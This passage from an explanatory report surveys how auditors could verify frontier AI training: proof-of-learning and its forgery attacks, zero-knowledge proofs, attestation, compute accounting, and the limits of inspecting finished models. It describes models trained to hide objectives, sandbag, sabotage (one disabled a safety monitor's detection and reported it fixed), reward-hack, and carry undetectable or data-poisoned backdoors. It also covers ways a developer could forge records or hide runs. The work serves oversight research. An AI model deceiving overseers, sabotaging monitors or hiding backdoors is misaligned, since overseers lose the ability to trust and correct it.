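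Marin, the open lab behind the Stanford model, also documents its work as it happens. It opens an entry on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for every experiment, and says it shares its mistakes too. Its retrospective on its 32B model links to the discussion, code and data behind the first phase of training. During that phase, the model's error spiked far more often than a smaller model's had. Some outsiders told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team also recorded how it had changed the batch size (how much data goes into each update) to suit the chips it had at the time. An auditor of a frontier model probably won't find notes this candid.

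Keeping good records doesn't seem to require a large staff. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days just one person kept the run going. A frontier developer may have good reasons not to publish such records, but it can hardly claim that it can't keep them. An auditor could use the published Olmo and Marin material as a checklist and ask the developer to share the same things privately.

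Such records let researchers find out when a behaviour first appeared. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints of open models for social stereotypes. In an OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters, the bias scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and stayed fairly stable afterwards. Researchers who had only the finished model might have blamed post-training and tried to fix the wrong stage. If a developer had kept its checkpoints, investigators could test them in the same way to find out when an agent learned to evade monitoring.

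Even these unusually full records have gaps. Ettinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that their published training mixtures are reconstructions of the data the model saw. They ran five major rounds of tests on candidate midtraining mixtures but reported only three in the paper. Some of the training data came from GPT-4o mini, which nobody outside OpenAI can trace. Marin gives July 2024 as the latest date of its base model's data only "to the best of our knowledge". Marin's staff curate its *Selected Experiment Reports* by hand and leave out any experiment that has no run or report.

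Yahia and colleagues found a more basic problem when they compared hashes. The documentation for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model says the released base model came from the third of several midtraining runs, but the hash of the released weights did not match that run's last checkpoint. The researchers think this difference may help explain a jump in performance scores at the start of post-training. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the released base model matched two other checkpoints labeled as coming from different stages of training, so at least one label is probably wrong. Three early checkpoints of the same model performed like untrained models, unlike the checkpoints around them.

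Nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead, and a mistake in uploading or labelling could explain all of this. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that verifies the evidence for claims about a file before letting it into training, fine-tuning or deployment. For OLMo 2, such a gate could have caught the mismatched hashes before release just by comparing the file to be released with the checkpoint named in the documentation. A frontier developer has far more checkpoints and far more people moving them, so it probably has similar mismatches, with no outsiders comparing the hashes.

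## Checking that the training record is true

Comparing hashes would catch a mislabelled checkpoint like OLMo 2's, but not a false entry that someone wrote and signed at the time. For example, if an engineer ran one stretch of pretraining on unfiltered data but the developer's log lists the filtered files and their hash, every signature and Merkle proof will still be valid.

To find the false entry, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log. They can repeat some of the training, ask for a mathematical proof, rely on signatures from the chips, or add up all the computing the company has used. Most of these methods have worked only on models far smaller than frontier models, yet the higher assurance levels depend on them.

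### Repeating part of the training

Each training step depends only on the weights before it, the next batch of data, the settings and any random numbers the software draws. An auditor with two neighbouring checkpoints can therefore start from the first, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with the second.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples used in each step, and hashes of those examples. It signs this record and publishes it with a timestamp. Later, a verifier re-runs the training between some of the saved checkpoints. Repeating the same training steps rarely produces exactly the same weights, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded ones.

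To save work, the verifier checks only the segments in which the weights changed most, because a forger who takes shortcuts tends to leave large jumps, while updates in real training tend to be small. The verifier also checks where the run began. If the developer says it started from random numbers, a statistical test can show whether the initial weights fit the claimed distribution. If it started from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.

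Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training. They were thinking mainly of thieves who claim to have trained a stolen model, and of hired workers who return false results. A developer hiding a forbidden dataset has different incentives, and might be willing to pay for training a second time. It also knows every random seed.

Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged the argument about how much computation a forgery takes. It presented a forgery that takes much less, in which the forger adjusts data points until they seem to produce the required change in the weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) added more attacks. It also explains that the verifier has to set the tolerance above the drift between honest re-runs but far below the distance between two separately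 trained models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists security against forgers and the computation needed to check very large models as unsolved problems.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery could leave an auditor with two valid records for the same model that disagree about whether it was trained on a given example. But the paper found that existing forgeries reproduce the weights too roughly to fool a verifier with a tight tolerance. A verifier can only use a tight tolerance if honest re-runs agree closely.

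In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof of training data as a successor to proof-of-learning. Their verifier can re-run segments of training, and it also looks for traces of the data in the checkpoints. A language model usually predicts text slightly better just after training on it. If the log places a document in the seventh segment, the model's error on that document should drop from the checkpoint before that segment to the one after. The auditor only has to run the model on a selection of documents, which takes far less compute than training. In tests on small language models, their methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. However, finding traces of the declared data doesn't rule out a small amount of undeclared data.

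### Why identical runs diverge

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction first and then adding 1 gives 1.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and may combine their partial sums in whatever order they finish. A different type of chip, a new software version or a different number of machines can also change the order. A change in order can slightly change the total, and because each training step builds on the last, these tiny differences can grow over a long run.

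The same problem affects finished models. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the server processed requests in groups, and the order of additions depended on the size of the group. After engineers rewrote the software to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers were the same, though they took longer to produce.

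In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh described a way for an auditor to repeat a training run on a different type of chip and get exactly the same weights. The developer calculates with more precision than it needs and then rounds. Where a value is so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor follows that record. The method worked across three types of NVIDIA chip, but on small models, the larger of which was a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million parameters.

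If the auditor uses the same type of chip as the developer, fixing the order of additions may be enough. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that fixing the order added 1.6% to 8.2% to the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. At the same percentages, a $260 million run would cost $4 million to $21 million more. The added cost could be much higher for developers that split single layers of a model across several chips, because the available settings for keeping communication between those chips in a fixed order reduce its bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

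The developer has to make these changes before training starts. An auditor who arrives afterwards can still re-run segments, but must allow a looser tolerance, and a forger can hide small alterations within it.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, and the developer has falsified the records of 10. The auditor picks n segments at random and re-runs them. The chance of missing all 10 false ones is roughly (1 − n/1,000)¹⁰, so the auditor has to re-run about 260 segments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer falsified only one segment, the auditor has to re-run 950 for the same chance.

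| False segments out of 1,000 | Segments to re-run for a 95% chance | Cost if the whole run cost $260 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 30 | About $8 million |
| 10 | About 260 | About $67 million |
| 1 | 950 | About $247 million |

Few auditors could afford the last two. Even a single false segment can matter, because a fairly short stretch of training can change how a model behaves.

Checking single steps would be much cheaper. In a run of a million steps, each segment contains 1,000. An auditor who checks 3,000 random steps has about a 95% chance of hitting a step in the one false segment, and repeating those steps costs about $780,000. But the auditor needs the full state of the model before each chosen step. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 14 terabytes, so saving one for every step would take 14 million terabytes and cost about $280 million a month in storage at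 the price used earlier.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest saving the weights for only the most recent steps and having the auditor choose which steps to check during the run. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the weights from the last 100 steps would take up 81 terabytes, which is little for a large computing cluster. The auditor, or at least the auditor's software, must be present for months. The developer must also commit to each step before it learns which ones the auditor will check, because otherwise it could behave honestly only on those steps.

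A lower chance of detection may be enough to deter some companies. Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies a standard idea from cryptography, that a cheat who wants to stay hidden gives up when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. An auditor who re-runs 50 of the 1,000 segments has a 5% chance of finding a single false one, so the penalty has to be more than 20 times the developer's expected gain.

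Hardware errors make even an exact comparison harder to interpret. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a rate of one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which gives roughly 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours. If those errors fell at random across 1,000 segments and each one changed the weights, about 10% to 63% of honest segments would fail an exact match. The auditor in the main example, who re-runs 260 segments, would find roughly 25 to 165 mismatches caused by hardware errors alone.

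If the developer logged a hash after every step, the auditor could trace a mismatch to the first wrong step among 1,000 with ten comparisons, halving the range each time. One corrupted number at that step would suggest a faulty chip, while a completely different update would suggest different data. But a careful developer could disguise cheating as hardware faults, and nobody yet has a reliable test to tell the two apart. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance how an investigation escalates after a mismatch.

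Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training examples. The auditor could check a recorded update using the saved attempts, then test a sample of them to confirm that the checkpoint produced them. The second check requires the developer to have saved the random seeds and kept the model's answers reproducible. If an attempt involved a live website or another company's model, the auditor may not be able to repeat it.

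### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running also requires the developer to let someone else use its data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer convince an auditor that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without disclosing them, much as a hash does. Software then turns the calculation into equations between whole numbers, which many systems encode as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier tests one of q possible points at random, a false claim passes with probability at most d/q. For a degree of a billion and 10³⁸ possible points, that limit is about one in 10²⁹. The verifier needs very little computation, but the developer needs far more than the original calculation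 took.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates three kinds of claim that a developer might prove: that a particular model produced an answer, that every step of training followed the declared procedure, or that the training or the finished model has a particular property. An auditor checking a training log mainly wants proof of the second kind of claim. This kind is the hardest to prove because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and much of the process is random.

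Published proof systems are far from able to handle frontier training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. At that speed, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which proves steps of a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the main model fixed and changing only a small add-on. It took about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. They also cite an estimate that proving a whole frontier run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. For a $260 million run, that would be $130 trillion, roughly the world's economic output for a year.

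Rounding causes problems here too. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, a verifier can choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes roughly 5,000 times less work than multiplying A by B again. The check works for exact whole numbers, but with a GPU's rounded arithmetic the two sides can differ slightly even when C is correct, so an honest developer would fail. Existing systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, but then they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that is acceptable for a model's answers but not for training, where the auditor wants to know what the GPUs actually computed.

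Their own design is meant to avoid both problems. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and procedure. During training, software publishes hashes of intermediate results, and a device on the network independently hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks random steps and random numbers within those steps, and the developer has to prove only that those numbers are right. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing a change that affected at least 1% of the numbers is at most about 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or one in 10²⁰.

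They estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working proof of concept could be ready in about three years. Both figures are uncertain because nobody has built the system. They list 13 open problems. The one they consider most dangerous to the plan is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step, in a GPU's own arithmetic, for a language model with even a million parameters. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only part of their weights for each token, although many frontier developers use all three.

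Liang and colleagues chose an easier claim to prove. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well a finished checkpoint does on text that the auditor selects. The developer has to commit to the weights first, so it can't tune the model to the auditor's text. Proving took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking took less than half a second. The team timed the main operations separately and used only short texts of 512 tokens. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, because the proof contains nothing about the training. The proof would help an auditor confirm a test score without seeing the weights, but it can't show which data or rewards produced the model.

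An older system, ZkAudit, comes closer to what an auditor of training data would want. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the developer commits to the dataset and the weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about both. In principle, an auditor could ask whether a particular pathogen paper was in the dataset and get a proven answer without seeing any other document. The first proof takes the most computation, so ZkAudit runs into the same limits at frontier scale.

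### Proving which model answered

Proofs about a model's answers have improved faster than proofs of training. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype with much lower overhead.

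Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a service that passes on requests could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could tamper with the reply on its way to the user. The user can't reliably detect either from the text. An auditor who tests a model over the internet has the same problem.

With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model once and then proves that this model produced each reply. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. On a single H100 chip, the software proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about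 19 megabytes, and a customer's computer can check it in about 17 seconds.

Proving a reply took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. No provider would do that for every reply, but proving one randomly chosen reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computing required. The provider would need to commit to all its replies before it learned which ones the auditor had chosen, and the proving software would have to reproduce the served replies exactly.

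The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the faster everyday version on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The software that produces the proofs has no such formal checking, but this matters less to an auditor because the verifier decides whether to accept a proof. A fault in the proving software is more likely to make a true claim fail or to leak a secret than to get a false claim accepted.

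FlashProve covers only the step from a fixed model to its reply. If a developer trained the model on unfiltered pathogen research but logged the filtered version, every FlashProve proof would still be valid. FlashProve would be most useful after other methods had linked the committed weights to a training record and to the auditor's tests.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation replaces most of that mathematics with trust in a chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts a protected job, it hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If the software also hashes its inputs and outputs, the auditor gets a signed statement that a specific program turned this checkpoint and this data into the next checkpoint.

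This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and companies already use it to run models. Anthropic has studied a similar arrangement to protect users' data and its own model weights, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the data. Large training runs are harder to protect because they involve thousands of chips and the links between them. In Intel's Atlas experiments, attestation for GPUs was still a problem.

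The auditor has to assume that the manufacturer designed the chip well, kept its keys safe and would not help the developer cheat, and that nobody has tampered with the machine. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's stated protections for the H100 do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. These attacks matter a great deal in an audit because the developer often owns the building. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server systems. The attacker can then use the keys to make unprotected software appear protected.

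How serious this is depends on who the auditor suspects. An American auditor and an American developer might both trust NVIDIA, and a company would take a large legal risk by attaching probes to its own servers. Cankaya considers rival governments, which probably wouldn't trust each other's chips or suppliers. His design instead puts simple recording devices on the network cables of existing data centres, and has a sealed facility re-run random samples of the recorded work. It also requires guards or cameras to monitor who enters the building and what they touch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips made for verification would take six to ten years to design, certify and install.

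Attestation covers only the chips from which someone requests a report. A developer could provide valid signatures for its declared run while training another model on other chips. To rule that out, the auditor would need a complete list of the chips and a signed history, with no gaps, of all the work done on each one.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts with that list. The auditor estimates how much computing the company's chips could have done, then subtracts the declared training runs, experiments, evaluations and customer use. A large remainder could be an undeclared run. The evidence might include purchase records, cloud bills, electricity meters and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. Records from outside the company, such as a supplier's delivery notes, are especially valuable because the developer can't rewrite them.

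A developer with 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the auditor can account for all but 5% of these, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations are missing, which is more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk. The accounts would have to be accurate to within about 3% to rule out one undeclared run at the threshold, and a gap that large could have an innocent explanation, such as idle or broken chips.

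Smaller runs are easier to hide. Pretraining a model like Olmo 3 takes about 10²⁴ operations, or 0.3% of the developer's total in this example. A short fine-tuning run to remove a model's refusals would use far less. Compute accounting can therefore support a claim such as that the company did not secretly pretrain another frontier model, but not that nobody changed this model after the audit.

The auditor also has to trust how the developer labels its work. A developer could record a training run as customer use, and reinforcement learning makes the two look more alike because much of it consists of a model generating text. Cankaya expects that totals, or the split between training and use, would not be enough to catch covert development, and wants evidence of each piece of work. Monitoring traffic between machines can help, because the machines in a large training run constantly exchange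 updates. But devices on the network can't monitor the links inside a single server, where a small fine-tuning run might fit.

The method fails if any chips are missing from the list. The company could rent unlisted chips through a subsidiary or have a partner do the training abroad. Auditors could look for payments to cloud providers and ask where each major checkpoint came from, since an undeclared run does little for the company unless the company eventually uses the resulting model or data from it.

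Auditors could do a simple version of compute accounting with existing technology if they had access to the developer's records. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company withdrew that check. An auditor with the job logs and bills could have at least roughly estimated the split.

### How ready each method is

An auditor would need to combine several of these methods. Re-running segments can expose false entries about a declared run, while compute accounting is meant to find runs that the developer left out. The table gives the state of each method in December 2026.

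| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | Readiness at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments | The recorded data, code and settings produce the recorded weights, for the segments checked | Full checkpoints; nearly repeatable training; a random choice made after the developer commits | Possible for small samples if the developer prepares in advance; very expensive if few segments are false |
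| Looking for traces of data in checkpoints | The model probably saw the declared data at about the declared time | Honest checkpoints; no new way to fake the traces | Research on small language models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training steps | Each proven step followed the declared procedure | Sound cryptography; a whole-number version of the model | Not ready; the largest example is one step of limited fine-tuning at 13 billion parameters |
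| Zero-knowledge proof of a checkpoint's score | The committed model gets this score on the auditor's text | The committed model is the one in use | Early prototype, with the main operations timed at up to 13 billion parameters |
| Provable inference (FlashProve) | The committed model produced this reply | Sound cryptography and code; a separate link between the model and its training record | Working prototype at 400 billion parameters; affordable only for samples |
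| Hardware attestation | Approved software ran on a genuine chip | A trustworthy manufacturer, safe keys and no physical tampering | Available for running models; unproven for training on thousands of chips |
| Compute accounting | No large block of computing is unexplained | A complete list of chips and data centres; accurate meters; honest labels | Rough checks are possible now with access; small runs remain invisible |

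## What inspection of the finished model and its data can miss

Few of those methods are ready for a frontier training run, so an auditor might prefer to skip the model's history and test the finished model. That would be enough if tests reliably found whatever training had put there. Researchers check this by hiding behaviours in models and counting how often auditors find them. The results are mixed, though auditors do better with access to the training data. Even with a complete and accurate copy of the data, they can miss a behaviour, because a few hundred documents can plant one and some harmful data looks harmless when read.

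### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model an objective that involved reward hacking (getting high scores through tricks instead of doing the task well), then trained it to conceal the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it.

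People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay it. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early idea. Researchers raised this to 42% by running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so these figures may be too high.

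Two kinds of tools were key to winning. Interpretability tools help auditors read a model's internal activity, and semantic search finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. If an auditor notices that a model keeps recommending bottled water, a search of the data might find documents that encourage this, and the same documents might explain a dozen other odd behaviors.

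Auditors can do badly without the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later experiment in which auditors had to identify the single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. In earlier experiments, successful tools had helped auditors trace the habits back to the training data. Without the data, auditors using other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. A new tool that turns the model's internal activity into readable text raised this to between 12% and 15%.

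Finding the symptoms is therefore much easier than finding the cause, so a developer could train away the chocolate and the requests for tips but leave the motivation in place. Training data won't always reveal the cause, though. Anthropic points out that the harmful data might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible.

### Success rates across many models

A single game provides little evidence about other flaws, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another fakes solutions to impossible coding problems. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents that described the model as having it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which was more effective. An AI agent questioned each model and won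 if any of its ten guesses was right.

The agent won 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the target's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that needed only its outputs.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent won 51.3% of the time against the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It won only 22.2% against the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that type, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made things worse. An auditor who doesn't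 know how a model learned its behaviour therefore can't tell which tools to trust, so the training history is useful even to someone who mainly wants to test the finished product.

Some behaviours are hard to find because they depend on who is asking. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it usually succeeded with models that had the weaker training. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different labs.

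In other cases the agent had good evidence but didn't understand it. For the model that faked coding solutions, an interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

The lower these success rates are, the less a clean result should reassure an auditor. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If a method finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If the method finds them only 22% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%.

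Real audits could do better or worse than this. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best, and a stronger one would probably succeed more often. But the agent also knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

Anthropic has also tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor was working again. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, classified all five correctly within two hours.

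Bowman had help from an automated auditor that had produced about 2,100 transcripts. On its own, it surfaced only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of them into an overall report. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An outside auditor should therefore ask for the transcripts as well as the overall report.

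The test was fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. A model that recognised the audit as a test might have behaved well throughout. Deliberate underperformance seems harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors could not see how the other team had trained the models or compare one suspect model with another. An outside evaluator with a single model to test is in much the same position. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditors could not identify the underperformers from the models' outputs alone.

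Auditors of real models have no complete list of the models' flaws against which to check their findings. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, placed Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them reasons to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, and many of these cases came from overeagerness. The figure is useful for comparing models, but nobody knows what other misbehaviour the scenarios failed to trigger.

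### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests should raise these success rates, but there is a mathematical limit. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

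Let h be an honestly trained model and h* a backdoored one. A test D examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h*) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that running the test many times doesn't help. "Efficient" means that the time the test takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A test that tried every possible input might work in principle, but it would take far too long.

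The first version of the result applies to any model, as long as the auditor sees only its outputs. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the least significant digits of the application, and the model approves any application with a valid signature. The bank doesn't have the private key, so it could test the model for years without finding an input that triggers the hidden approval.

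An auditor who could read the model might notice the signature check. The second version applies even when auditors have the weights and the training data, but only for two simple training methods, random Fourier features and a network with a single hidden layer. In this version, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start.

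An auditor who checks a training log by repeating the run with the recorded random numbers would miss this kind of backdoor. The repeated run would produce the same backdoored model, and the log would be accurate in every detail. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together so that no single party can control them.

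The theorem assumes that someone deliberately designs the backdoor, so it doesn't show that harmful behaviours which arise by accident in ordinary training are undetectable. No one has proved the stronger version for large language models trained in the usual way. A company may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each input, although this works only if the company knows roughly how much the attacker can alter the input.

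*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples cannot make its trigger too hard for a defender to learn. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

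But the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know the backdoor exists won't have any. Kaneko states that the result covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor.

### 250 documents among a billion

An attacker doesn't need to control much of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training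 tokens. Researchers had generally assumed before this that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack.

The experiment tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a more complex one might take more documents. The models were also much smaller than frontier models. The team didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor. However, when the team fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, which is closer to what a real attacker might want, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage.

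Suppose a developer trained on a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an auditor reads n of them chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is about

1 − (1 − n/1,000,000,000)²⁵⁰

For a sample of one million, this is only about 22%. To reach 95%, the auditor has to read about 12 million, which would take one person about 100 years of full-time work at one minute each.

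An AI could read 12 million documents, but it would also have to recognise the poisoned ones. If it recognised only half of them, it would need to read about 24 million documents for the same chance of finding one. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would raise about 12,000 false alarms across the 12 million documents, which would contain only about three poisoned ones on average. A filter for garbled text would probably catch the gibberish in this experiment, but an attacker with a different aim could write fluent documents.

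Searching is far more efficient than sampling once the auditor knows what to look for. If a test of the finished model revealed the trigger phrase, the auditor could search all billion documents for it, find the poisoned ones and ask where they came from. Without the phrase, even an auditor with the complete dataset could have little idea that anything was wrong.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

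Sometimes the data contains nothing that looks suspicious. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a properly formatted number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

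In their experiments, this worked when both models came from the same base model, but not when the bases differed. Their explanation is that training a student to imitate its teacher on any task can move its weights towards the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared base by a small change Δ, and J describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and Δ is

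Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and normally moves it closer. That change includes the love of owls. If the two models start from different weights, this guarantee disappears.

Other teams have reproduced the effect. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found that a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. They also trained a simple classifier to tell number sequences written by a teacher with a planted preference from ordinary ones, but it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the effect varied widely, and one of the three models they tested hardly showed it.

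More worrying traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated at chess by hacking the game. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another student partly learned a backdoor. It answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none with a male name, although its training data contained neither names nor French. Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone.

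It isn't clear how strictly the teacher and student models have to share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that none of three animal preferences transferred between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures, though it was usually much weaker. In one family of models, among students whose preference rose above that of every control, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.

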